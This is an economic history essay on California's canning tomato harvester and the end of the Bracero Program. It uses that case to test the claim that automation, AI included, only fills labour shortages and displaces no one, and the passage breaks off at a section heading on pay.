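# Labour shortages and machines: what the mechanization of harvests shows about the case for AI automation

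## What counts as a labour shortage, and how one could lead to machines

Harvest mechanization replaces hand picking with machines that cut, shake or dig up a crop and load it for transport. In the United States, it spread to sugar beets, cotton, canning tomatoes and wine grapes during the twentieth century. The growers, engineers and officials who promoted it often said that growers could not find enough pickers. Companies and governments now cite similar shortages, in single occupations or across whole countries with ageing populations, as a reason to adopt artificial intelligence (AI). Because the farm cases are older, economists and historians have had time to find out what happened to the workers.

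### The shortage argument

Written out, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Employers cannot find enough workers at reasonable pay.
2. The machine does the work that the missing workers would have done.
3. So the machine fills empty jobs and displaces nobody.

Displacement means the loss of jobs or hours by workers whose tasks a machine takes over. The argument that machines fill a shortage without displacing anyone can be sound. If pickers have left for better jobs in town and growers can't afford a wage that would attract replacements, a harvesting machine displaces no one.

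Both premises can fail. The first depends on what counts as "reasonable", and the growers who make the argument also set the pay. The second can fail even when the first is true. Suppose a grower has 100 picking jobs and fills 80 of them. A harvesting machine would not be limited to the fifth of the field that lacks pickers. If it picks everything, it also replaces the 80 people already working.

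### Shortage and scarcity

Economists have never agreed on one definition of a labour shortage. In *How Do We Know Occupational Labor Shortages Exist?*, Barnow, Trutko and Piatak (2013) define it as a sustained state in which employers want more workers than are available and willing to work at the prevailing wage and conditions, in a particular place and time. Köllő, Nagy and Tóth argue in *How to Define Labour Shortage* that in a market without frictions, talking about a labour shortage makes as little sense as talking about a shortage of Ferraris, because a buyer who pays enough will get one.

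Labour scarcity, as distinct from a shortage, is a fall in the supply of workers, whatever then happens to wages. Either can occur without the other, though they often occur together and people use the words interchangeably. An invented farm district, based on the supply-and-demand pattern that Barnow and colleagues draw, illustrates the difference. Each extra ten cents an hour in wages attracts 50 more pickers, but farms then want 50 fewer because some fields become unprofitable.

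| Hourly pay | Pickers the farms want | Pickers willing to work | Shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 1,000 | 700 | 300 |
| $1.10 | 950 | 750 | 200 |
| $1.20 | 900 | 800 | 100 |
| $1.30 | 850 | 850 | 0 |

At $1.00 the district is 300 pickers short. A rise of 30 cents ends the shortage by drawing 150 more pickers and leading farms to give up 150 of the jobs they had hoped to fill. Growers who say that higher pay would reduce their acreage may well be right, but higher pay could still end the shortage.

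Now suppose a factory opens nearby and 200 fewer people are willing to pick at any given wage. At $1.30 the farms still want 850 pickers, but only 650 turn up. If pay rises to $1.50, the farms want 750 and 750 come. The shortage is then over, though pickers are still scarcer than before the factory opened. A grower in that district might still say there are no workers, meaning none at last year's wage.

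A shortage is hard to distinguish from a tight labour market in practice. Some vacancies exist in any healthy labour market, and Barnow and colleagues concede that no precise line divides the two, so they look at what employers do. They expect an employer with a shortage to recruit harder and further afield, use more overtime, lower the entry requirements, improve pay or conditions, bring in machinery, or turn down work. They also expect pay to generally rise faster than in occupations with similar requirements. Around the time of the 2008–2009 recession, they studied home care workers, pharmacists, physical therapists and special education teachers. There had been earlier reports or evidence of shortages in all four occupations, but they found no shortage in any of them.

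Employers' complaints alone are weak evidence of a labour shortage. Köllő and colleagues report that more than 80 per cent of industrial firms in Hungary complained of a shortage while barely 2 per cent of jobs were vacant. They also cite a study of Russian industry in which the firms that complained were less efficient than average, paid less, and did not raise pay when short of workers. But they do not dismiss the complaints altogether, because some firms expect no suitable applicant and so never advertise a job, which leaves it out of vacancy counts.

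### Why a shortage can last

If a pay rise ends a shortage, a shortage that lasts for years needs explaining. One explanation came out of American alarm in the 1950s over a shortage of engineers and scientists. Arrow and Capron (1959), in *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises*, argued that pay takes time to respond, and that if demand keeps growing, pay never catches up. Arrow (1958), in *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands*, worked out the mathematics for many linked markets. For a single market, suppose demand grows by *e* workers a year, employers raise pay each year by *k* dollars for every worker they are short, and each extra dollar of pay closes the gap by *m* workers. The shortage then moves towards *e*/(*km*) and stays there.

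In the invented district, each extra dollar of pay closes the gap by 1,000 pickers. Suppose demand grows by 100 pickers a year, and growers raise the wage by five cents a year for every 100 pickers they lack. The shortage settles at 200 pickers, because growers then raise pay by ten cents a year, which closes the gap by 100 pickers a year and offsets the growth in demand. If growers reacted twice as quickly, the shortage would settle at 100, with pay still rising by ten cents a year.

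Pay rises throughout an Arrow–Capron shortage, so slow adjustment to growing demand is not a good explanation when employers report a shortage for years but pay stays flat. The theory also suits engineers better than lemon pickers, whose work doesn't require a degree. Harvests have a different timing problem. During the seasonal peak, the weeks when a crop or district needs the most workers, a ripe crop can spoil before growers find out what wage would have attracted enough of them.

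Employers' power over pay is a second explanation, and this one is compatible with flat wages. Economists call an employer with this power a monopsonist. *Monopsony Power in the Market for Nurses* (Sullivan, 1989) sets out the reasoning, which Donald Yett had applied to American hospitals in 1970. A hospital that has to raise its wage to attract another nurse must also pay the higher wage to the nurses it already employs. It would hire more nurses at the current wage, so it reports vacancies, but it will not raise the wage to fill them.

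Suppose one grower does all the hiring in the invented district, before the factory opens, and pays a legal minimum of $1.00. At that wage 700 people work and the grower would like 1,000. Attracting 50 more means paying everyone $1.10, which raises the hourly wage bill from $700 to $825. The 50 new pickers would therefore cost $2.50 an hour each, but on the farms' demand figures their work is worth at most $1.60, so the grower keeps the wage at $1.00 and goes on advertising. Then someone offers a machine that does a picker's work for $1.40 an hour. The grower buys enough machines to do the work of 100 pickers, and nobody loses a job. The shortage argument is true here because the grower kept pay down. If several growers had competed for pickers and bid the wage up to $1.30, none of them would have bought the machine.

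How much power real employers have over wages is an open question. Sullivan estimated that an additional nurse's work was worth about 79 per cent more to a hospital than the nurse's wage over one year, and about 26 per cent more over three years. But Sherwin Rosen had pointed out that nurses move in and out of work freely and can work for employers other than hospitals. Staiger, Spetz and Phibbs (2010) call the evidence on this power "quite mixed". UCLA Anderson Review, however, reports a consensus that employers who face little competition for workers underpay them even when labour is in short supply.

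Farms differ from hospitals, but growers have had ways to act together. In the late 1930s, a Senate subcommittee under Robert La Follette Jr. investigated California's farm employers. According to Rural Migration News' *Mexican Braceros and US Farm Workers* (2020), it concluded that growers' associations had enlisted state and local police to hold down wages and keep farm workers out of unions.

The remaining explanation is imported labour. Martin and Mines (1983), in *Alien Workers and Agriculture*, trace it to the 1880s, when California's fruit and vegetable farms hired Chinese workers who had built the transcontinental railroad. After Congress shut out further Chinese immigrants, large growers expected to have to split their orchards into family farms. They never had to, because other groups took the work: Japanese, Filipinos, Mexicans, families from the Dust Bowl, then Mexicans again.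 Cheap seasonal labour made farms more profitable, so buyers bid up the price of land. A newcomer who paid that price could not make a living with family labour alone.

That history makes the word "shortage" ambiguous. A farm whose land price, crop and layout all depend on cheap pickers will be short of workers as soon as the supply stops. The grower's distress will be real, but the farm came to need so many pickers partly because cheap labour was available earlier.

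### The Bracero Program

The largest of these arrangements was the Bracero Program, under which Mexican men worked on US farms on temporary contracts between 1942 and 1964. The two governments signed the first agreement on 4 August 1942 as a wartime measure, but admissions reached only about 62,000 in 1944 and fell below 20,000 in 1947. The programme grew after the war, especially once Congress gave it a firm legal basis with Public Law 78 in 1951, and admissions peaked at about 445,000 in 1956. Rural Migration News counts 4.6 million admissions over the whole period, but many men came several times, and the number of individuals was between 1.5 and 2 million.

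These workers, known as braceros, were concentrated in a few crops and places. In October 1959 about half of the 275,000 then at work were in Texas, mostly picking cotton. In California they made up two-thirds to four-fifths of the tomato harvest workforce from 1955 to 1958. San (2021), in *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*, puts their share of all seasonal farm labour in 1964 at about 11 per cent. Among the 16 crops in that study, foreign workers' share ranged from 2 per cent in tobacco to 55 per cent in lettuce.

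Under the law, a farmer could hire braceros only if the Department of Labor certified that no US workers were available at the prevailing wage and found that the braceros would not harm the pay or conditions of US workers. President Harry Truman signed the act with evident reluctance. In a message to Congress, he said that these safeguards had "little meaning" while employers could hire people who had crossed the border illegally (Truman Library, 1951). He quoted a presidential commission that wanted farms to offer jobs decent enough for domestic workers to stay in. The commission had also concluded that wartime braceros depressed farm wages.

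The procedure is circular. If braceros hold down pay in a district, the prevailing wage there is low, few local people will work for it, and the department finds a shortage. Under Presidents Eisenhower and Kennedy, the department's own officials concluded that farm wages did not rise where braceros dominated the workforce. Economists have since disputed how much braceros affected pay, but the officials' conclusion shaped policy. From March 1962 the government required growers to offer braceros at least the statewide average farm wage, which in some districts was considerably higher than local pay. Congress then let the programme lapse, and its end on 31 December 1964 is called the Bracero exclusion.

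The timing matters to any claim that the bracero exclusion led growers to adopt machines. Admissions had already fallen from about 438,000 in 1959 to 178,000 in 1964, so growers were losing braceros well before the programme ended. Rural Migration News also lists the mechanization of cotton and sugar beets among the reasons it ended, so in those crops machines at least partly caused the loss of workers.

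### From scarce workers to new machines

In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), John Hicks gave the classic statement of the idea that scarce labour leads to machines. He argued that a change in relative prices prompts invention aimed at "economizing the use of a factor which has become relatively expensive", which economists call induced innovation. H. J. Habakkuk used the idea in 1962 to explain why nineteenth-century American manufacturers mechanized faster than British ones. Robert Allen used it to explain why cotton-spinning machines spread quickly in high-wage Britain and slowly in France and India.

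Labour scarcity does not encourage technology in general. Acemoglu (2010), in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, points out that scarcity also leaves fewer workers to use a new tool and less profit to pay for it. In most standard models of economic growth, scarce labour therefore slows technical progress. Acemoglu argues that the effect depends on whether a technology lowers or raises labour's marginal product, which is the output that one more worker adds. Scarcity encourages the development and adoption of technologies that lower it, which Acemoglu calls strongly labour saving, and discourages those that raise it, which he calls strongly labour complementary.

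In the proof, output is *Y*(*L*, *θ*), where *L* is labour and *θ* is the level of technology. An inventor raises *θ* until the gain from one more step no longer covers its cost. Losing workers increases that gain if the cross-derivative ∂²*Y*/∂*L*∂*θ* is negative and reduces it if the cross-derivative is positive. The same cross-derivative also measures how the technology changes labour's marginal product. So a fall in the number of workers speeds up a technology only if the technology reduces what an additional worker adds to output.

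*Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change* (San, 2020) contrasts a new fertilizer with a tomato harvester. The fertilizer raises the output of a given crew, so it sells better where there are more workers. The harvester lets a farm bring in the same crop with fewer people. In San's model of machines like the harvester, the inventor can never charge more than the wage of the labour replaced, so when wages are higher, the inventor can charge more and has more reason to invent the machine.

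Acemoglu adds that the same fall in labour supply can speed up technological change in some industries and slow it in others, which may help explain why some crops lost their pickers and never got a machine. In a competitive labour market, a pay rise imposed from outside, such as a minimum wage, generally has the same effect on technology as a fall in labour supply. By that reasoning, the 1962 wage rule could have encouraged mechanization before any braceros had to leave.

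This is awkward for the shortage argument. People who defend a machine by pointing to scarce workers are relying on induced innovation, and that theory works only for machines that weaken the position of the workers who remain. In the invented district, after the factory has opened, pay is $1.50 an hour, 750 people are picking and there are no vacancies. Growers then buy a machine that does a picker's work for $1.40 an hour, and pay falls to match. At that rate the farms want the work of 800 pickers, 700 people are willing to do it, and machines do the rest. Scarcity led growers to buy the machine, and as a result 50 people have lost their work and the other pickers earn ten cents an hour less. Acemoglu does show that pay can rise in the long run under technology of this kind, because past advances make later ones easier and the whole economy grows, but a picker gets little from that in the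 year the machine arrives.

### Four questions for each case

Whether a particular machine filled vacant jobs or displaced workers is a question of fact, and the answer may differ from crop to crop. Four questions help to settle it.

1. Did scarcity come before the machine's development, and before its adoption? The dates can lie far apart. Engineers may have started work while pickers were plentiful, and growers may have bought only when pickers ran short. In that case scarcity explains the purchase and leaves the invention unexplained.

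2. Had pay risen, and could more pay have filled the jobs? Rising pay is a sign that growers had tried. Flat pay points to employers' power over wages or to imported labour. Many pickers earn a piece rate, meaning pay by the amount picked, so a fair comparison needs hourly earnings as well as the rate per box.

3. Who or what caused the scarcity? Workers who leave for better jobs have gained by going. Workers whom a government sends home have not. And if growers lost their pickers by refusing to raise pay, the shortage was partly their own doing.

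4. What happened afterwards to jobs, pay and concentration, which is the movement of production into fewer and larger farms? A simple count before and after will mislead. In the invented district employment fell from 850 before the factory opened to 700 after the machine arrived, but 100 of those 150 jobs would have gone without any machine. Pay, meanwhile, rose from $1.30 to $1.40, and a grower could truthfully say that pickers earned more than before. Without the machine they would have earned $1.50.

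## Canning tomatoes in California: what prompted the harvester

Canning tomatoes are made into paste, sauce, ketchup and juice, so some bruising is acceptable. Even so, workers in California picked nearly all of them by hand until the mid-1960s. They filled wooden boxes holding about 50 pounds and went over each field several times because the vines kept setting new fruit. Miyao and Hartsough (2010), in *History of Mechanized Harvesting of Processing Tomatoes in California*, estimate that harvesting 75 tons a day took 30 efficient workers.

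Machines already did the planting and cultivation, so growers needed few workers for most of the year but 30,000 to 50,000 at the seasonal peak. Runsten and LeVeen (1981), in *Mechanization and Mexican Labor in California Agriculture*, judge that this seasonal demand made the Bracero Program more critical to canning tomatoes than to all other California crops combined.

### Research that growers hardly wanted, 1942–1958

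During the Second World War, shortages and strikes led the University of California's agricultural engineers to reconsider which machines to develop. They made canning tomatoes a high priority because the crop relied heavily on seasonal pickers. UC Davis' *Tomato industry saviors* dates the breeding work to 1942, when Jack Hanna, a vegetable researcher at the university's Davis campus, began looking for tomatoes that would ripen together and survive machine harvesting. The Bracero Program began the same year.

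Hanna had watched one immigrant group after another work the fields, and he acted on a forecast that California might eventually "run out of nationalities" for its hardest jobs. The remark appears in Science for the People's *No Hands Touch the Land* (1978), an article by campaigners who opposed the university's spending on such machines. At first Hanna kept the idea largely to himself. According to Soundings' *Revolution in the Tomato Industry*, a local history, he tested tomatoes for firmness by throwing them onto a road, then bred from the plants whose fruit survived.

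In 1949 Hanna took his results to the engineers, and Coby Lorenzen, who had trained in aeronautics, started on a machine. The engineers concluded that the plant still needed drastic changes, so most of the work over the next ten years was breeding. The two men had little money and no research assistants. De la Peña (2013) reports that a professor who worked with them remembered them as "kind of the laughing stock around here".

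Growers could have paid for faster progress, but their association gave only small grants, such as $1,000 in 1956. Runsten and LeVeen attribute this to the Bracero Program, which supplied pickers at a constant wage throughout the 1950s. Flavio Martinez, who picked tomatoes as a bracero before settling in California in 1957, told Science for the People that growers paid ten cents for a 50-pound box. According to the article, the piece rate stayed the same for a decade. At that rate, growers paid pickers $4 for a ton of tomatoes, so a machine could have saved them very little.

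### Designing the plant and the machine together

The harvester cut the whole plant at soil level, lifted it, shook the fruit off and threw the vine back on the field. Conveyor belts then carried the tomatoes past a dozen or more people riding on the machine, who removed green or damaged fruit and clods of earth. The remaining tomatoes dropped into bins that held over 1,000 pounds.

The plant had to suit almost every step of the machine harvest. A machine that cuts the vine can harvest it only once, so the fruit had to ripen at the same time. The vine had to be small and bushy. The tomatoes had to come off when shaken, and they needed thick skins to survive the fall into a deep bin. Round fruit rolled back down the sloping conveyor, so Hanna wanted an oblong tomato.

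The machine had to change as well. Separating the fruit from the vine was the hardest part, and Soundings reports that Hanna and Lorenzen tried fifteen methods over ten years, including combing, clawing and centrifugal force. In the late 1950s another engineer, Steven Sluka, solved the problem with "straw walkers", a device borrowed from grain harvesters.

Neither man could finish his part of the work without the other. If a tomato burst, its skin might be too thin or the shaker too rough, and they could find out only by running a new variety through a new prototype. Hanna needed months to breed a hybrid and months more to grow it, and the two men usually drove to El Centro, near the Mexican border, once a year to test. Some tomatoes burst at the blade, some stayed on the vine until the shaker crushed them, and others collapsed under the weight of fruit in the bin. As late as 1958, a prototype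 crushed a variety that had taken ten years to develop.

Hanna eventually chose VF-145, nicknamed the "square tomato", after working through about 2,000 lines. De la Peña dates the breakthrough to 1959, and Soundings dates the variety's release to 1961.

The same mutual dependence applies to fruit harvests in general. Robert Fridley, an engineer at Davis, wrote in *Tree Fruit and Grape Harvest Mechanization Progress and Problems* that engineers must work out the mechanics, breeders or growers must modify the plant, and someone must adapt handling and processing. Fridley warned that failure in any one of these can prevent success. This dependence helps explain why a sudden shortage could not have produced a tomato harvester within a season or two. When growers finally wanted one, they relied on seventeen years of breeding that they had mostly ignored.

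### The "crash program" of 1959

In 1959, debate and action in Congress first showed that the Bracero Program might end. The more progressive growers reconsidered the harvester, and their association gave the researchers more money for what Runsten and LeVeen call a "crash program". The engineers had a prototype in the field that year, but it was not yet practical. In November, MacGillivray, Zahara and Clemente (1959), in *Harvesting canning tomatoes*, were still studying how to save hand labour "pending development" of an economic harvester.

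On 1 September 1960, about 2,000 farmers and other spectators watched a harvester with Sluka's separator at work on a farm near Clarksburg. The Blackwelder Manufacturing Company licensed the university's patent and put 25 machines into service in 1961. Blackwelder had already built a sugar-beet harvester with the university. Many tomato growers also grew beets, so these growers had already seen a machine replace hand harvesting. A team at Michigan State University was testing its own tomato harvesters, and several other machines were on trial by 1962.

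The university did most of the research because private firms had less reason to. Thousands of farmers across the country grew cotton and sugar beets, which gave manufacturers a large market. The market for canning tomato harvesters was smaller and more regional, and mechanization required a new variety of tomato as well as a machine. Soundings' *Tomatoes in the Delta, Part 1 of 2* (2019) describes the university as the "focal point" through which the different parts of the industry could deal with one another.

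Strikes gave growers another reason to worry. Union organizing among farm workers began to succeed around the end of the 1950s, and a series of strikes in 1960–61 reached the tomato fields. Growers had used imported workers to break strikes in the late 1940s, and they tried it again in the early 1960s with some success. Without braceros, they would no longer be able to do this. Runsten and LeVeen argue that the strikes convinced growers the end of the programme would bring serious labour conflict and higher pay.

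Instead of mechanizing, growers could have offered fewer people steadier work at better pay, as lettuce and lemon growers later did, but that would have required close-knit groups of growers to recruit and manage a workforce together. Tomato growers hired through labour contractors or temporary associations, and many did not plant tomatoes every year. They could also have lost the crop to Mexico, where Del Monte and other canners had recently set up operations. People in the industry widely believed that canning tomatoes would follow if pay rose far enough to attract domestic workers.

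### Why canners had to agree

A grower needed the canner's consent to plant tomatoes suited to the harvester, because almost all canning tomatoes were grown under contract, and every contract specified the type of seed and set limits on quality. Collins and Mueller, two economists who studied the ties between growers and canners, explain that the canner gained some control over the quantity, quality, location and timing of deliveries, while the grower gained an assured market. Growers' cooperatives did some canning, but they had only a small share of the industry's capacity.

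Canners had reasons to refuse machine-picked tomatoes. They would have to rebuild their receiving yards for bulk bins, wash and sort more, and change their hours of operation. The fruit would also be lower in quality. Growers would save on picking, while canners would bear much of the expense of handling the fruit.

Some small independent canners were interested from the beginning, but the major firms gave the project little encouragement until the early 1960s. Del Monte did not begin research on new tomato varieties until the mid-1960s. As the Bracero Program ended, one group of canners paid more for machine-harvested tomatoes to encourage growers to switch, while another tried to pay less for them.

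The end of the bracero programme changed the choices of canners as well as growers. A canner could insist on hand-picked fruit while braceros were available, but doing so afterwards risked leaving it with too little fruit to can. Once the major canners accepted machine-harvested tomatoes, some bought harvesters and leased them to their growers, and others looked for new, large growers who were willing to buy the machines.

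### How quickly growers switched, and what they saved

Runsten and LeVeen give figures both for braceros in the tomato harvest and for the share of the crop that machines brought in:

| Year | Braceros at the seasonal peak | Braceros' share of peak workers | Share of crop harvested by machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 37,210 | 85% | 0% |
| 1961 | 34,960 | 80% | 0.5% |
| 1962 | 46,240 | 86% | 1.3% |
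| 1963 | 38,100 | 85% | 1.3% |
| 1964 | 37,870 | 89% | 3.5% |
| 1965 | programme over | – | 20% |
| 1966 | – | – | 70% |
| 1967 | – | – | 80% |
| 1968 | – | – | 92% |
| 1969 | – | – | 98% |
| 1970 | – | – | 100% |

Growers could buy a harvester from 1961, but few did so while they had braceros. According to Soundings, 250 machines were in service in 1965, including 158 bought that year, and growers bought another 512 in 1966. *Contradictory Impacts* (2021), an account by The Henry Ford museum, describes manufacturers' advertisements promising that farmers could save their businesses by replacing scarce labourers with machines.

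Runsten and LeVeen, citing Schmitz and Seckler's *Mechanized Agriculture and Social Welfare* (1970), put the harvester's saving at $5.41 to $7.47 a ton after deducting the cost of the machine and interest at 6 per cent. Growers received $25.40 a ton in 1964, so the saving was between a fifth and three-tenths of the price.

The harvester cut labour costs partly because it made one pass through the field instead of three to six. Huffman (2012), in *The Status of Labor-saving Mechanization in U.S. Fruit and Vegetable Harvesting*, reports that harvest labour fell about 45 per cent, from 5.3 hours a ton to 2.9. Most of the rest of the saving came from lower wages, because growers paid the sorters on the machine 15 to 25 cents an hour less than pickers.

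That saving is larger than the $4 a ton pickers earned at the piece rate Martinez remembered. Growers may also have saved on other things, such as supervision. But a grower who still paid braceros ten cents a box probably couldn't have saved as much. A good part of the machine's advantage seems to have come from the rise in pickers' pay.

Growers also bought the harvester before it worked well. In the first year of mass production, nearly every machine had to go back to the workshop for repairs. The tomatoes were still too soft and ripened too unevenly, causing large losses in the field. Average yields fell from 21.0 tons an acre in 1964 to 17.1 in 1967, before recovering to 21.2 in 1968. Weather may explain some of the drop, but growers were also learning to use the machine in those years. Hanna himself reported in 1968 that about a quarter of the VF-145 crop had cracks from impact. Breeders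 did not solve these problems until after 1970.

### Did scarcity bring the machine?

The tomato harvester is usually explained as induced innovation: a wartime labour shortage started the research, and the loss of the braceros raised pay and led growers to buy the machine. Runsten and LeVeen accept that the harvester fits this pattern "superficially", but they think the explanation hides the conflict that led to the change in pay. In their view, what growers called scarcity was "a scarcity of labor that is willing to work for very low wages", and in poor conditions.

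They build this into a general thesis about California farming. Growers and governments had managed the supply of farm workers for decades, so growers did not simply have to accept whatever supply there was. During the First World War the federal government waived the head tax on Mexican immigrants. In 1935 Congress left farm workers out of the law that protected union organizing, and from 1942 the government itself recruited braceros. On this reading, growers preferred cheap labour to machines and turned to the harvester only when they lost control of the supply of workers.

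Neither account fits the dates perfectly. A wartime shortage can explain why the engineers took an interest in tomatoes, but not why Hanna and Lorenzen kept going through the 1950s, when pickers were plentiful and their pay was flat. A loss of control cannot explain this either, because growers still had control and were barely supporting the work. The research survived because a public university employed a breeder who expected a shortage that might never have come. Huffman's statement that the anticipated end of the Bracero Program spurred the research is fair for the crash program, but that prospect arose too late to explain the work that Hanna began in 1942 or Lorenzen in 1949.

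Between 1959 and 1964, tomato growers were responding to a labour shortage that had not reached them. National bracero admissions fell by more than half, but tomato growers employed 37,140 braceros at the 1959 peak and 37,870 at the 1964 peak. Tomato workers' pay also hardly rose, going from 100 in 1960 to 104 in 1964 on Runsten and LeVeen's index, although they write of rising farm wages after 1958. The index for US farm workers in general reached 113. Consumer prices rose by about 5 per cent, so tomato workers' real pay was no higher in 1964 than in 1960.

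Runsten and LeVeen's explanation fits better here, because growers were responding to political news that Congress might take away their workforce. But the strikes began after the crash program, so they did not prompt it, though they may have strengthened growers' resolve.

California growers had left the tomato harvester alone for four years, but after 1964, once the braceros were gone, they rushed to buy it despite its faults. The loss of those workers could explain the rush. The harvester and the new tomato may also have just been becoming good enough, in which case growers would have switched within a few years anyway. Evidence from one state cannot rule that out. But growers in Ohio, who had different farms, weather and tomato varieties, kept picking by hand, so the existence of a machine was not enough to make growers switch.

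The two accounts differ less than Runsten and LeVeen suggest. Induced innovation requires only that labour become more expensive, and ending a programme that supplied almost nine-tenths of the pickers was bound to do that.

Their argument is stronger on who caused the scarcity. Congress ended the bracero programme against the strong objections of California growers, who had built up a crop that depended on it. The braceros had not left for better jobs. So the growers did not cause the scarcity of 1965 by refusing to raise pay that year, though they had avoided having to raise it during the previous decade.

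The 1965 harvest offers some evidence on whether higher pay could have filled the jobs. Tomato workers' pay rose by about a quarter that year. Machines harvested only 20 per cent of a crop of nearly 2.5 million tons, so people still picked almost 2 million tons by hand, compared with about 2.9 million in 1964. Some of the pickers were Mexican contract workers whom the government admitted as a transitional measure. But US farms employed fewer than 17,000 such workers at the 1965 peak, less than half the number in California's tomato fields alone a year earlier.

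Hand picking fell by about a third after growers lost the programme that had supplied almost nine-tenths of their pickers. Higher pay evidently attracted many other people, possibly including Mexicans without papers, who growers seem not to have expected would keep coming. There were still too few pickers for a crop as large as 1964's, although growers had also planted about 14 per cent less land. In 1966 machines harvested 70 per cent of the crop, and growers never had to find out how many more pickers a further pay rise would have attracted.

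## Canning tomatoes in California: jobs, wages and farms after the harvester

California growers harvested about 3 million tons of canning tomatoes in 1964, nearly all by hand, and about 3.4 million tons in 1970, all by machine. Because the two crops were similar in size, comparing them shows how much harvest work the machines replaced.

### How much harvest work disappeared

Runsten and LeVeen reproduce a series that measures harvest work in work-weeks. One work-week is one person working for one week.

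| Year | Crop (thousand tons) | Work-weeks per ton | Total work-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 3,003 | 0.126 | 378,500 |
| 1965 | 2,468 | 0.108 | 267,400 |
| 1970 | 3,363 | 0.046 | 155,200 |
| 1975 | 7,271 | 0.035 | 252,600 |

One worker harvested about eight tons of tomatoes a week in 1964 and about 22 in 1970. At the 1964 rate of 0.126 work-weeks per ton, the 1970 crop of 3,363,000 tons would have taken about 424,000 work-weeks, but growers used only 155,200. The slightly larger crop would have added about 45,000 work-weeks to the 1964 total, but higher output per worker removed about 269,000, so harvest work fell by 59 per cent.

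By 1975 the crop had more than doubled again. Harvest work rose by 63 per cent from its 1970 level but was still a third lower than in 1964.

The machine explains only part of the early fall in work. Half of that fall came in 1965, the first harvest after the Bracero Program ended, when machines picked only a fifth of the crop. Growers harvested 18 per cent fewer tomatoes that year, and the smaller crop alone explains about 67,000 of the 111,000 work-weeks lost.

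Friedland and Barton (1975), in *Destalking the Wily Tomato*, put the harvest workforce at 50,000 in 1964 and 18,000 in 1972, a fall of 64 per cent. Work-weeks fell by only 45 per cent over the same period. If both sets of figures are right, the average worker had less than eight weeks of harvest work in 1964 and more than eleven in 1972.

Most of the 1964 pickers were braceros, who would have lost their jobs even without the harvester. Campaigners therefore overstated its effect when they took the difference between the two counts, 32,000, as the number of pickers it had displaced.

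The harvester displaced the few domestic workers who already picked tomatoes and many of those who came to the fields in 1965. It also removed openings that domestic workers might have filled later. Flavio Martinez, the former bracero who had settled in California, remembered the 1965 harvest with nostalgia. According to Science for the People, the jump in pay seemed likely to attract enough pickers to replace the braceros soon. When the machines arrived, other people had begun to take the braceros' old jobs, which the shortage argument assumes were empty.

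### From pickers to sorters

The hand-picking crews had been all male. About 80 per cent of the workers on the machines were women, and over 90 per cent of the workforce was of Mexican descent. A 1965 University of California study had recommended that growers hire women for this work.

While tomatoes were being harvested both by hand and by machine, growers paid sorters $1.40 an hour, and hand pickers averaged $1.65. Runsten and LeVeen cite a slightly larger gap of 20 per cent. They say sorters earned about half as much as cannery workers who did the same job, and attribute the difference to the lack of a union and the absence of white or male workers. In their view, growers could pay the women less because many were supplementing a family income, worked only part of the year and were unlikely to organize.

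The way pickers and sorters were paid may be a simpler explanation for some of the gap between them. Pickers earned a piece rate, so they could make more by picking faster. Sorters earned an hourly wage and had to keep up with a conveyor belt whose speed they did not control.

Sorters stood instead of stooping, but they could rest only when the machine stopped. Martinez became a sorter and worked ten to twelve hours a day, seven days a week, through an eight-week harvest, with a bandana round his head against the dust and noise. A smaller group of workers, mostly men, got skilled jobs as drivers and mechanics, which paid considerably more and often lasted all year.

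### Did other jobs make up for the loss?

Cheaper harvesting encouraged farmers to grow more tomatoes, and a bigger crop needs more people to haul and can it. In 1978 Brandt, French and Jesse estimated that these new jobs roughly matched the number lost in the harvest. Defenders of the harvester still make this claim.

Two of the three economists, Brandt and French, soon revised it. In *An Analysis of Economic Relationships and Projected Adjustments* (1981), they built a statistical model of the tomato industry and ran it with and without the harvester. Comparing the two runs separates the harvester's effect from that of growing demand for ketchup and paste, which would have created jobs anyway. Nobody knows what hand pickers would have cost after the Bracero exclusion, so Brandt and French tried several assumptions. The table gives millions of hours of work in California in 1977 under three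 of them.

| Type of work | With the harvester | By hand, pay as it was | By hand, labour cost up 60% | By hand, labour cost doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvesting | 11.6 | 40.0 | 34.4 | 30.7 |
| Canning | 35.5 | 31.6 | 27.2 | 24.3 |
| Growing the crop and assembling it for canning | 10.1 | 9.0 | 7.7 | 6.9 |
| Total | 57.1 | 80.6 | 69.3 | 61.8 |

Total work in the industry was 47 per cent higher in 1977 than in 1960, but under every assumption it would have been higher still without the harvester. Counting a job as 500 hours, or ten weeks of 50 hours, Brandt and French put the net loss at about 47,000 jobs if pickers' pay had stayed in line with what growers actually paid, and about 9,400 if labour costs had doubled. They thought the first case very unlikely. In a later article, *Mechanical Harvesting and the California Tomato Industry* (1983), they concluded that the new work offset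 "much, but not all" of the lost harvest work.

New work in growing, hauling and canning offset some of the harvest hours lost to the machine, but how much depends heavily on the cost of pickers. At the actual pay, the new work replaces less than a fifth of the lost hours. If labour costs are doubled, it replaces three-quarters, because expensive hand picking would have left California with a smaller crop to can. The case that the harvester saved jobs is therefore strongest if workers really were scarce. If growers could have hired enough people at a modest increase in pay, the harvester eliminated many more jobs than it created.

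The estimates also depend on how much work hand picking took. Brandt and French assume seven hours a ton, while Huffman's figure is 5.3. At 5.3 hours, the harvester slightly increases total work in the doubled-cost case but still reduces it in the 60 per cent case.

A larger uncertainty is whether canners would have moved to Mexico without the harvester. In the model, California loses only about a fifth of its 1975 crop even if labour costs double, and Brandt and French expected any extra imports to be minor. If the industry was right to fear a much bigger move, the harvester saved cannery jobs that, in the model, would have stayed in California anyway. Runsten and LeVeen also think some production would have moved to Mexico after the braceros returned there, in which case rural Mexico might have gained jobs without the harvester.

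Even if the totals had balanced, displaced pickers would not necessarily have found new jobs. Runsten and LeVeen consider it very unlikely that farm workers moved into the cannery, manufacturing and transport jobs that came with the larger crop. Those jobs tended to go to skilled, unionized workers, and farm workers were largely cut off from that part of the labour market. Distance was another obstacle. In *Labor's Dwindling Harvest*, a study of fruit and vegetable mechanization across California, Barnett, Bertolucci and colleagues (1978) reported that a new workforce did much of the machine-harvest work, often in different districts, and that some local labour markets had severe underemployment.

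The timing of cannery work made things worse for displaced pickers. The 1970 crop was only 12 per cent larger than the 1964 crop, so much of the extra cannery work came years after the picking jobs had gone. Because canneries are busiest during the harvest, a migrant who used to pick tomatoes between other crops could not easily fit a cannery job into the same route.

This is an inference from how the labour market worked, because nobody seems to have tracked what the displaced pickers did next.

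### Pay

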